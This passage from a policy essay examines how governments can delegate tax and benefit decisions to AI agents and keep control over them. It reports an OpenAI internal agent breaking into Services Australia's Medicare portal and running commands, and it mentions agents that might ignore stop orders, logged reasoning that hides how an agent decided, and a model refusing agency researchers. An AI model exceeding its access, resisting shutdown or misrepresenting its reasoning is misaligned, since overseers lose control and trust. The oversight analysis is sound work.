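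The Department of Human Services did not appeal against these rulings. It accepted the result for each person who won but went on averaging everybody else's income. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that few people noticed because the decisions would have become public only if the department had appealed to the tribunal's second tier. By not appealing, the department also avoided bad publicity.

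The delay mattered because roughly four in five of the scheme's reviews took place from around the time of Carney's first ruling onwards. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the scheme carried out about 220,000 reviews before 2017 and about 930,000 afterwards.

The scheme ended only after the government conceded the point about averaging in the Federal Court in November 2019. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts that relied on averaging, and Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024). The judge who approved the settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it.

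In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). It also criticised the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office, one of the bodies that should have stopped the scheme. Several of the Commission's recommendations aim to prevent officials from ignoring tribunal rulings.

McCubbins and Schwartz's theory assumes that politicians want to hear the alarm because they gain by responding to it. In this case the government was counting on the money, and complaints went back to the department that was causing them. Cameron and Gordon (2023) argue in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* that an alarm's effect depends partly on whether anyone can verify it. Verification was not enough here, since a reasoned ruling by a law professor is about as well verified as an alarm can be.

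A department that settles each complaint privately can look as if it has few problems. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) finds that states with more capacity and more digital administration have fewer publicly recorded AI failures, but the data don't show whether they make fewer mistakes or handle them out of public view. Similarly, a year with few publicly recorded failures by the refund agent would not show that it had made few mistakes.

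### Appeals written by AI

Most people who received Robodebt letters never reached a tribunal. AI tools may help more people reach one by explaining a decision, finding the relevant rule and writing the appeal in minutes.

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for surges of this kind in 12 countries. Among 2,288 services, they found 84 cases in which demand had changed and officials or a reputable source blamed AI. Officials themselves blamed AI in 58 of those cases. Some German social courts attribute most of a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI-written claims, and some of the letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. Almost always, a chatbot had written the text and a person had sent it. The researchers do not claim to have proved what caused the surges, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed.

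Britain's benefit appeals are a good test of such claims. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) shows that they were fairly stable from spring 2022 until autumn 2025, then jumped. They reached 46,000 in April to June 2026, up 55% from 30,000 in the same months of 2025. Appeals rose by 52% for the main disability benefit and 48% for Universal Credit. Computer Weekly's *Flood warning* reported that appeals had risen by more than 60% since the first AI tools for benefits appeared in 2022, which suggests a more gradual rise alongside the tools. The statisticians do not name a cause and think it too early to say whether the trend will last.

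AI could still be responsible for the rise in appeals, since chatbots became much better at this sort of work during 2025. But appeals also increase when more people apply for a benefit or the department refuses more applications. IFS's *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* finds that more than half of the recent growth in asylum appeals and in appeals over special educational needs came from a rise in applications. Dividing benefit appeals by refusals would help show how much of the increase comes from people being more willing to appeal, but the tribunal figures alone are not enough to do this.

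Claimants won 60% of benefit hearings in spring 2026, the same share as the year before. This is only weak evidence that AI hasn't made appeals weaker, because the average case took 37 weeks, so most of the appeals that judges decided that spring had probably begun before the jump.

*Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* (Guy and Tomlinson, 2026) reports that the judge in charge of the Administrative Court in London suspects that people without lawyers are using AI to file claims. The court received 2,630 applications for judicial review in the first half of 2026, against 3,647 in the whole of 2025. IBTimes UK's *Britain's Employment Tribunal Backlog Hits 64,000 Cases as AI Drafted Claims Rise* describes a worker who used a chatbot to write a 282-page employment tribunal claim with 67 allegations. He told the judge that he meant to rely on about a tenth of them, but could not say which. A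 new employment law may explain part of the tribunals' backlog. AI is probably adding to appeals in Britain, but nobody has shown by how much.

Easier objections are partly good for oversight, because a nurse with one refused claim can now object almost as easily as a firm that files 20,000 claims a year. However, *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) treats the difficulty of raising an alarm as one factor in how much a legislature learns from it. An objection that took an evening showed that the claimant thought it worth the time, so it was better evidence of a strong case than one made with a click.

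Governments may respond by making complaints harder again. In 14 of Schmitz and colleagues' 84 cases, they had already added obstacles, which can include fees and limits on access, and in 21 they had introduced AI tools to help with the extra work. Obstacles are quick to introduce, but they deter poorer people and those who are bad with computers the most, and AI agents will get past most of them.

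The refund agent's office has little excuse for doing this, because the agent refuses so few claims that a few dozen officials could give every refused claimant an hour. Long letters are the greater danger, since nobody can read 4,000 pages in an hour. But each refusal relies on an entry in a tax register, so an official can check the entry and leave most of the letter unread. New claims are harder to plan for. Schmitz and colleagues expect tax returns to be among the most exposed services, because they are worth money and people find them tedious. If AI tools double the number of refund claims, the office will need more staff, and the treasury will need more money for the refunds parliament has promised.

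### Central logs and independent records

The United Arab Emirates requires every federal AI agent to connect to its "control tower", which logs the agent's actions and reasoning so that people and other AI systems can audit them continuously, according to McMullen's *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*. McMullen runs a company that sells security for AI agents, but the description fits what the UAE's minister for AI has announced.

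A central log lets an auditor follow a case through several ministries, and lets one team check all of them for the same fault. It is also the only kind of active monitoring that covers every action.

A log cannot show that a decision was right. A perfect log of Robodebt would have recorded hundreds of thousands of correct divisions by 26. The logged reasoning may not be how the agent reached its answer, and the AI systems that read the log may make the same mistakes as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. An AI reviewer is still worth having because it can read all 2 million claims, but the people who check a sample of claims must check the reviewer's work too.

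The log also belongs to the government whose agents it records. McMullen argues that an auditor should be able to verify a record without trusting the agent or the company that supplied it. In her example, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access in June 2026 to systems behind a statistics portal of Services Australia, which pays benefits. Services Australia learned of the access in September, when OpenAI reported it.

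Engineers can make a log hard to falsify by giving each entry a digital signature and a short code calculated from the entry before it. Altering an entry later breaks its link to the entries that follow. An agent or an official could still leave something out, so the office needs a second record from a system the agent does not control. The payment system keeps its own list of orders, and the bank keeps a list of transfers. A program can compare both with the agent's log every night and find even a single transfer with no matching decision, which a sample of 299 would almost certainly miss.

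The log should point to documents in the claims database rather than contain them, because a log with full copies of 2 million people's receipts and letters would be a tempting target for thieves.

### The monitoring field

For the refund agent, this part of the mandate might read:

Each week officials decide 180 claims without seeing how the agent decided them. They draw 60 at random from all claims, 60 from refusals that nobody has contested, and 60 from groups that the national audit office chooses. The audit office adds 20 files with known mistakes and publishes the share of those mistakes that the officials catch. Every night a program compares the agent's log with the records of the payment system and the bank, and reports any difference to the Director and the audit office. The audit office keeps a copy of the log that the tax office cannot change. When a tribunal rejects a ground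 for refusal, the agent stops refusing claims on that ground the same day. Within 60 days the Director either appeals or reopens every earlier refusal on that ground, and tells parliament which she has done. The tax office may not charge for an objection or reject one because software wrote it.

The weekly reading takes about 33 hours, a little more than one full-time reviewer's work. The random part covers 3,120 claims a year, enough to detect an error rate of 0.1% if the reviewers recognise the errors. An office that has replaced several hundred clerks could easily afford ten times as much reading, and it probably should do that much in the agent's first year.

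Tribunals also make mistakes, and under this clause a single one could stop the agent from refusing claims on a valid ground. This is acceptable here because the agent refuses only about 165 claims a day, and officials can decide those until the appeal is over. A benefits agency that refuses thousands of claims a day might need a court's permission to keep using the ground during the appeal.

The Director's notice about tribunal rulings should go to a parliamentary committee chaired by an opposition member, because the government's own members may be as reluctant as the minister to learn that a popular saving is unlawful.

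## Vendors, sub-agents and competing instructions

A company trained the refund agent's model and sets rules for its use, and the agent may hand parts of a claim to other AI agents. Either arrangement can move power away from the Director, to whom parliament gave it. The weekly checks account for neither, because they treat the agent as working alone and answering to one authority.

### The rule against passing power on

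Under an old legal rule, a delegate may not delegate. Parliament presumably had a reason for giving a power to a particular person or body, and passing the power on defeats that choice. In 1953 the English Court of Appeal held that the suspension of a group of London dockers was void because the board with the power to discipline them had left the matter to its port manager. The legal scholar John Willis had argued in 1943 that the rule is only a presumption about what the legislature meant, which clear words or practical need can displace. The Carltona principle displaces it for officials in a minister's own department, but not for a company.

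American courts have been harshest when government power is delegated to private businesses. A 1935 statute let the producers of more than two thirds of the country's coal and the representatives of more than half the miners agree on maximum working hours for the whole industry. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the companies' interests might conflict with those of the competitors they bound. Congress then passed an act that let industry boards propose coal prices but gave a federal commission the power to approve, reject or change them, and the Court upheld it in 1940.

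Under these cases, a ministry may let a company's model propose the result of a claim if somebody in the ministry can reject it. The Court has not required officials to use that power often. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a private non-profit company calculated the figures behind the telecoms charge, and they took effect if the commission did nothing for 14 days. The Court accepted this because the commission had final authority. A tax office would probably pass the same test even if nobody read the agent's decisions, so passing it proves little. The point about conflicting interests is more useful. For example, a vendor that also sells tax software to the public would gain if the refund agent made things harder for people who file without that software.

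Congress told the Federal Communications Commission to decide which parts of their networks the big telephone companies must lease to competitors, and the commission left some of these decisions to state regulators. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington struck this arrangement down. It presumed that an agency may delegate to its own staff, but not to outsiders, even public ones, unless Congress has clearly allowed it, because delegating to outsiders may blur lines of accountability. Agencies could still use outsiders to gather facts or give advice. By that standard, a ministry may buy a service that reads receipts, but it needs a statute before it lets an outside company settle claims.

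The European Union's rule on delegation comes from a 1958 Court of Justice judgment. The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let two private bodies in Brussels charge steelmakers levies to subsidise imported scrap. It admitted that it adopted the bodies' figures without being able to add anything to them. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill, and the court annulled the bill. The court held that an authority cannot delegate more power than it has, so the Brussels bodies owed steelmakers the same reasons and the same access to the courts as the High Authority did. An authority must delegate expressly, and it may delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use it can check strictly against objective criteria. If it delegates wide discretion, it also hands over responsibility for the policy.

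The court loosened this doctrine in 2014. A regulation let the European Securities and Markets Authority ban short selling (betting that a price will fall) if the practice threatened the financial system and national regulators had not done enough. Britain objected that this power involved wide discretion. The court upheld the power because the regulation set conditions for its use, required the authority to consult others and left its decisions open to judicial review. But the authority is a public body created by the Union's legislature, and the court contrasted it with the private bodies in *Meroni*. A ministry could not safely use the 2014 ruling to justify giving discretion to a company.

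Of these cases, *Meroni* provides the best checklist, although it binds the Union's institutions rather than national ministries. A tax office that followed it would set the criteria for refusals itself, give the same reasons it would give without a vendor, and be able to correct the model's conclusions. An office whose staff can only copy the model's result onto a letter is in the same position as the High Authority in *Meroni*.

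A vendor whose software applies a formula can fairly say that it decides nothing and has only sold a tool. But a language model fills gaps in its instructions according to its training, which gives its vendor some influence over decisions. The sample law leaves the vendor little of this influence, though some remains because the agent still judges the evidence.

### Two sets of instructions

In Strøm's pure model an agent has a single principal, but the refund agent has instructions from both the Director and the vendor. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank the company's own instructions above those of the business that deploys the model. The company has therefore decided in advance whose instructions prevail in a conflict, and the tax office may not learn of a conflict until a claim gets stuck.

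Vendors exert this influence partly through training, which shapes all of a model's answers. Safeguards that run alongside the model can also detect requests the vendor considers harmful and sometimes block them. Customers promise to follow a usage policy, but the policy may not be included in the model's training or instructions. If a pest controller claims the cost of rat poison, a safeguard against chemical weapons might stop the agent from reading his invoice, even though no law or rule forbids the claim and no official has objected to it.

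A vendor's usage policy can conflict with the whole mandate. In October 2025, OpenAI's policies barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in certain areas, including essential government services. Refusing a €400 refund may not count as high-stakes, but the tax office should get the vendor's answer in writing before it builds anything. The policy was sensible and close to what a court might have required, but no legislature had voted for it, and the company could change it.

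Ferreira distinguishes an agent's mandate from its ownership. Whoever holds the mandate decides what the agent is entitled to do, while the owner keeps it running and can shut it down. A vendor may therefore operate an agent whose mandate belongs to its customer. If the Director withdraws the mandate, the agent loses its authority even if the vendor keeps running it. A shutdown by the vendor leaves that authority intact, but 5,500 people a day are left waiting for an answer.

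### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The U.S. Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for the department always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

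On 24 February 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk within days.

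The department had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, that the statute before her covers the risk of sabotage by an adversary, and that Anthropic was not one. She added that the department was free to choose another vendor.

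On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the majority asked only whether the secretary's judgment was reasonable and did not require a bad motive on the company's part. The dissenting judge thought this statute also required malicious intent.

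Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. For now, the Department of War may keep Claude out of its own supply chain.

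The department's argument starts from the chain of delegation. Congress and the Constitution set the limits on the armed forces, voters elect the president who commands them, and nobody elected Anthropic. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. His under secretary, Emil Michael, said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits but expected the department to call for permission in real time. If that was the offer, making an officer telephone a supplier during an operation is a serious problem. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its usage policy. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute concedes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor supplying critical technology and then reserving control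 over lawful uses of it.

Anthropic agreed that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. It said it had never objected to a particular operation, and it repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company's petition for a rehearing argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

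The courts also differed over how much control Anthropic had. Judge Lin found it undisputed that the company could not see the department's requests, alter a deployed model or shut it down, and had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. The appeals court worried about what goes into the model before deployment. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority noted that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, and held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. This appears to be an episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which Judge Lin described as a problem with the ordinary commercial model that Anthropic worked promptly to fix.

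Neither court had to decide who ought to set such limits. Under the theory of delegation, the department has the stronger argument in principle. Limits on what a government may do to its citizens belong in statutes, and a company that can rewrite them is a poor substitute for a legislature. But a company that declines to sell something for a given purpose is not exercising public power, and the buyer can go elsewhere. Hegseth said that many other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. The objection to vendors' limits would be much stronger if every capable supplier imposed the same limits.

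Punishing the vendor also has a drawback for the government as principal, because the vendor knows things about the model that the buyer does not. If a company risks exclusion for calling its product unsafe for some task, other companies may keep quiet. The department could answer that a vendor should warn its customers and let them decide. That division of responsibility seems right for a tax office, provided the warnings are public. The case for letting the vendor refuse is stronger for weapons, where a mistake can't be corrected on appeal.

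### Helpers and the containment rule

AI agents often divide their work by writing instructions for other agents, called sub-agents, and combining their results. This saves time, lets a cheaper model do the simple parts and keeps the main agent from losing track of a long file. The refund agent might have one sub-agent read the receipts and another look up the wage record, then draft the letter itself.

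Each handover is a small delegation, and the old legal rule suggests how to limit it. If A₀ is the set of actions the Director may take, A₁ the refund agent's set and A₂ a helper's, then

A₂ ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₀

The sign ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. Under this containment rule, authority can shrink at each step but never grow. *Meroni* applied the same idea to the High Authority, which could not give others powers it lacked.

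The rule is easy to break by accident. Under the mandate, the refund agent may open only the wage record of the person whose claim it is deciding. Suppose the office saves money by reusing a helper built for tax inspectors, which logs in with the inspectors' account and can read every wage record in the country. A claimant writes that her employer made the same mistake for all its staff and suggests comparing her record with theirs. The refund agent asks the helper for the records, the helper sends them, and the letter to the claimant includes a colleague's salary. Each login stayed within its permissions, but the refund agent obtained records its mandate did not allow it to open.

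Computer scientists have known about this problem since at least 1988, when Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write to a protected directory so that it could record usage statistics. When a user told it to save some output under the name of the billing file kept there, it overwrote the bills. Hardy called the program a confused deputy because it held authority from two sources and had no way to distinguish which one it was using.

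The remedy is for the helper to act with the refund agent's authority instead of its own. The agent gives the helper a short-lived digital pass, which the database checks along with the helper's login. In 2014 Google researchers described such passes, called macaroons, to which any holder can add restrictions that later holders cannot remove. Before giving the helper a macaroon, the refund agent could limit it to the current claimant and to ten minutes of use.

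Limiting each helper to the authority of the agent that started it does not cap their total spending. The refund agent may pay out €3 million a day. If it started ten helpers with the same limit, together they could pay out €30 million a day. The helpers therefore have to share one limit, and the payment system has to track the total.

A sub-agent should have all the duties of the agent that delegates to it, even though it has less authority. If it finds text in a receipt that is aimed at the software, it has to report that text. If it returns only "receipts total €400", the refund agent won't know there was anything to escalate.

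Technical standards for connecting agents don't settle who is in charge. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that current protocols can show that an agent had technical authorisation, but not under what legal authority it acted or whether anyone validly granted that authority. The paper also asks what the chain of command is when an organisation's agents conflict, and proposes a registry that ties each AI system to a legally responsible person. A single tax office can use a simpler arrangement. If one sub-agent reports that a claimant had no job and another finds her payslips, the conflict goes to an official.

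Long chains of delegation are hard to oversee even when every step complies. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, argues that oversight fails once a chain is too complex for people to follow or revise. The argument is theoretical and concerns people who use agents for their own affairs, but an official hearing an objection faces the same difficulty. She has time to read the work of a refund agent and two helpers, but would not if the helpers had started helpers of their own.

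### Who held the records at Services Australia

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. OpenAI was using it internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from papers that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file.

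OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The delay in reporting the breach was more serious. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past runs and had documented it by 12 August. It told Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the event, by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff opened the email the following afternoon. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

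Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay and that investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach. Until OpenAI wrote, the company apparently had the only record that anyone had recognised as a breach, and it chose when to share it.

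The agent was not working for Australia, so no Australian mandate could have covered it. A ministry can write a duty to notify into its contract with its own vendor, but needs a statute to cover other companies' agents. The incident is still good evidence for what a contract should contain. In 83 days the refund agent would decide more than 450,000 claims. The office must also be ready to receive the warning, since an urgent message can sit in the wrong inbox over a weekend.

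### The clauses on vendors, helpers and notification

For the refund agent, this part of the mandate might read:

> The vendor supplies the model but decides no claims, and it may not instruct the refund agent about a claim or a class of claims. A public annex to this mandate lists the vendor's rules of use and every restriction it knows it has built into the model that could affect a claim. The vendor may decline in advance to supply the model for a purpose. If one of its restrictions stops the agent from handling a claim, an official decides that claim. The refund agent may give parts of a claim to helper agents that run on the tax office's systems. A helper receives only permissions that the refund agent holds, for one claim, and loses them when the agent has finished with it. All helpers share the refund agent's limits on money and numbers. A helper may not pay or refuse a claim or start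 another helper. It must log its work and report anything the refund agent would have to escalate. If helpers disagree about a fact that affects the result, an official decides the claim. The vendor must tell the Director within 24 hours if it has reason to believe that its model has exceeded its authority in the tax office's systems or has a fault that could affect claims, and must hand over the relevant records within three days. Tax office staff monitor an address for these notices day and night. The Director informs the audit office at once and parliament within 14 days.

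The annex can list only the tendencies from training that the vendor knows its model has. The tax office can find some of the others by recording the claims the agent declined to process and looking for what they have in common.

Banning helpers from starting other helpers will slow the work somewhat, and an office with more complicated tasks, such as auditing companies, might need to allow another level. It should do so only after checking that an official can still trace a sample of cases from the payment back to the Director's instructions.

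Vendors may resist the 24-hour rule, because early suspicions often turn out to be wrong and a notice to a government can become news. The mandate could let the Director keep an unconfirmed notice confidential for the 14 days before she reports to parliament. Even then, no large company may accept the clause from a small country. Several tax offices could then jointly ask for the same terms, or parliament could put the duty into the enabling law, which would bind any company that wants the contract.

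## Time limits, model changes and taking the power back

When a vendor reports a fault in the refund agent's model, the Director can act on it only if she can stop the agent and find people to decide the claims instead. Parliament faces the same difficulty when the enabling law comes up for renewal. Delegation is democratic only while the principal can withdraw it, because a delegate whom nobody can remove no longer holds power on the principal's behalf.

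### How democracies withdraw power

Voters can take power back at elections without showing that a member of parliament did anything wrong, because her mandate ends anyway and she has to ask for another. Heads of agencies and central banks often serve fixed terms, so a minister or parliament must decide whether to reappoint them. A statute with a sunset clause likewise lapses on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Britain's parliament, long suspicious of standing armies, must pass a new act at least every five years or the law governing its armed forces expires.

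An end date gives a delegate a reason to do well and makes the principal look at the delegate's record. It also shifts the task of winning a majority from those who want to end a power to those who want to keep it.

Legislators can still renew a power out of habit. The Patriot Act of 2001 made it easier for American investigators to demand business records. Congress set that power to expire in 2005 but extended it repeatedly, and it lapsed only in March 2020, when Congress and the president could not agree on terms.

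An end date cannot motivate an AI agent, which gains nothing from being reappointed, but it can force the minister to review the agent. Somebody has to set that date, because software runs until someone switches it off. The public may also not know which model is acting for it. The government announces a new minister, but a vendor can replace the model behind a refund agent overnight without telling the public.

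The loss of staff is harder to repair. If a clerk needs 15 minutes for each claim, 2 million claims a year take 500,000 hours, or about 310 full-time clerks. If the office stops hiring when the agent starts work and 15% of the clerks leave each year, about 160 remain after four years, enough to process half the claims. The enabling law then lapses unless parliament renews it. Members of parliament who think the agent does bad work must either renew its power or delay a million refunds a year, and most would probably renew it.

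Rost proposes a two-part test of reversibility for an AI system in a governing role. Identifiable human institutions must have the authority to shut the system down and the abilities needed to use that authority. The mandate meets the first condition because it lets the Director stop the agent at any time, but it meets the second only while the office still has people who can decide claims.

### The competence-control dilemma

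Principal-agent theory mostly treats delegation as a problem of information. *Competence versus control* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2020) describes a more basic problem of power. A government picks an intermediary for its expertise or its capacity to get things done, and the intermediary then has leverage because it can withhold those benefits. Tight control reduces this leverage but also weakens the competence the government wanted. For example, a ministry that relies on one institute for flood forecasts will hesitate to overrule it, but if the ministry insists on approving every forecast, the best forecasters may leave.

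Wuttke and colleagues apply this dilemma to AI in government. As an office replaces specialists with software, it loses the people who could check the software or do the work without it.

I think only half of the dilemma applies to AI agents. A language model gets its abilities in training and does not lose them when the tax office caps its payments at €750, so strict limits take up officials' time but don't make the model less competent. The other half gets worse, because the office loses its own skills and the vendor gains leverage.

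Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, analyse what happens when people let AI agents operate their accounts on digital platforms. Once a user and the agent's provider have adapted their work to a platform, the platform's owner can threaten to shut them out and demand a larger share of the gains. An AI vendor could put similar pressure on a tax office that had built its procedures around its model.

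Rittberger, Ruffing and colleagues (2024), in *The competence-control dilemma and the institutional design of European Union agencies*, think that principals can soften the dilemma by separating control over people from control over decisions. The European Medicines Agency largely sets its own processes and priorities, but its staff are under fairly tight control. Legislators did the reverse at the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre. The study covers formal rules, so it does not establish how the agencies behave in practice. For an AI agent, the equivalent of control over people is control over which model does the work. A tax office cannot train a model itself, but it can refuse a new version, and it can make up for its weak control over the model by controlling decisions strictly.

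### An experiment on dependence

Wuttke and colleagues also tested how citizens react to AI in government, using a survey experiment whose hypotheses they registered in advance. They analysed answers from 1,198 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant read three short descriptions of how a country might handle tax returns, welfare applications and bail. The researchers randomly assigned one of five versions of each description.

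In one version, people did the work, with delays and some mistakes or inconsistency. In another, an AI system made the work faster and more consistent. The other three kept these benefits but each added a problem. In the tax vignette on dependence, the office had laid off many auditors, the system had made systematic errors with self-employed people, and the remaining staff lacked the expertise to find the cause. In the vignette on contestability, officials approved most of the AI's decisions without reading them, and the AI also carried out the first review of objections. In the vignette on assessability, meaning whether anyone can understand the decisions, the manufacturer refused to disclose the system's data and rules.

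After each vignette, participants rated their agreement with two statements about trusting the government and two about losing control over its decisions. The table gives the averages on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Version | Trust in government | Perceived loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| Benefits and dependence | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| Benefits and poor contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
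| Benefits and poor assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Describing the benefits raised trust by half a point, but it also made people feel less in control. When the vignette described dependence, 81.6% of answers on loss of control were above the middle of the scale. The effect was strongest for tax, where the average score rose from 3.98 to 5.48. For welfare, dependence lowered trust by only 0.24 points, which could be due to chance. In each of the three versions that described a problem, between 65.6% and 70.5% of answers favoured less AI in government.

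An earlier trial with 301 other people suggests that readers infer dependence without being told about it. Those who read only about benefits agreed more strongly, by 0.81 points, that the government could no longer function effectively without AI, compared with 1.57 points for those who read about dependence.

Wuttke and colleagues call the danger "failure by success". An AI system pays refunds sooner and costs less, so the government uses it more widely and keeps fewer specialists. Later, people notice that nobody can check or replace the system, and they lose the trust they had gained from its early results.

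The experiment is weak evidence for a process that takes years, because it compared people who had just read different texts. Wuttke and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios were hypothetical and that their participants, drawn from a paid online panel, were not a random sample of the population. The vignettes are also strongly worded, and the one on dependence describes a tax authority "at the mercy of the AI system". No version described a human-run office with equally serious faults, so some of the drop in trust may be a reaction to reading about a failing office. Nor did any version describe an office that had kept its experts and rehearsed shutting the system down, so the experiment cannot show whether such precautions would restore confidence. The office would need them even if the public never noticed its dependence, because parliament cannot take a power back from an AI system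 if nobody else is able to use it.

### Who can switch an agent off

In the United States, 29% of federal agencies have a documented procedure for switching AI agents off, according to Market Connections' *From Adoption to Accountability* (2026), a two-page white paper covered by PYMNTS. The software company ServiceNow sponsored the paper, which recommends a "control tower" for AI agents. ServiceNow's technology chief made the same recommendation when the findings came out.

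The white paper does not give the number of respondents or the survey questions. According to Government Executive's *Agencies eye agentic AI but readiness questions linger* (2026), the survey covered just over 200 technology executives in March. An editor's note discloses that Market Connections belongs to the outlet's parent company. The percentages describe individual executives, several of whom may work for the same agency, and nobody seems to have checked their answers against agency documents.

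Only 37% of respondents reported a pilot or anything more advanced. Agencies still researching AI agents have nothing to switch off, so the 29% could mean that most agencies with an agent have a procedure, or that few do. Some answers are also hard to reconcile. About 84% of respondents reported documented escalation policies, but only 20% reported defined policies for testing agents before use or for using them. In a separate MeriTalk survey of 100 federal IT decision-makers, only 35% had defined steps for human review or escalation, although 94% thought their organisations were prepared on security and oversight. Differences in question wording probably explain much of the gap between 84% and 35%.

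The surveys suggest that many officials are planning for agents before they have worked out how to stop them. Even a documented procedure would not prove much unless it had been tested. An interviewee in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* said, "A kill switch you haven't tested in production isn't a control," and recommended a rehearsed plan that settles who may stop the system, what triggers the stop, what takes over its work, and who informs the regulator and the customers.

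To stop the refund agent, the office has to close its accounts in the claims database and the payment system. An instruction to stop works only if the agent obeys, and it may no longer do so. The office also needs to decide what happens to payment orders already in the queue. An office that has never tested a shutdown may find that the bank sends them anyway.

### When a changed agent is a new delegate

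Clause 5 of the sample law forbids the Director from starting the system until she has tested it on past claims and published the results. A lawyer could argue that she started it only once, in the first year, and that every change since then has been maintenance. The mandate should therefore treat a changed agent as a new delegate whenever the evidence used to approve it no longer applies.

A new version of the model is a clear case, because the office ran its tests on the old one. A newer model is not always better at a particular job, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra. A lower effort setting deserves the same treatment. Vendors often let customers stay on a fixed version, but they also retire old versions, so the tax office will eventually have to deal with a model change.

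New tools expand what a model can do without changing its judgment. If the office lets the refund agent write to claimants, tests of how well the agent reads receipts would not show whether it asks thousands of people for papers they do not need. The office has to test the new tool together with the old ones, because two permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together.

New data can mean access to another register, such as the property register, which might lead the agent to judge claims by the claimant's wealth. That access needs a legal basis as well as new tests. Data can also change without a decision by the office. If a large payroll company redesigns its payslips, the agent may start to misread them. An approval rule cannot catch this because nobody has a change to submit, so the office has to rely on its weekly checks.

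A new task needs more than good test results, because clause 6 of the sample law leaves additions to parliament.

Rewording the instructions should not automatically end the agent's approval. The Director's staff may reword them every week, and if they needed a new approval each time, the office would stop correcting its mistakes. The mandate already requires most changes to be published 30 days in advance. A quick test on past claims can show whether a rewording has altered more than the staff intended, and a large difference in the results should trigger the full procedure.

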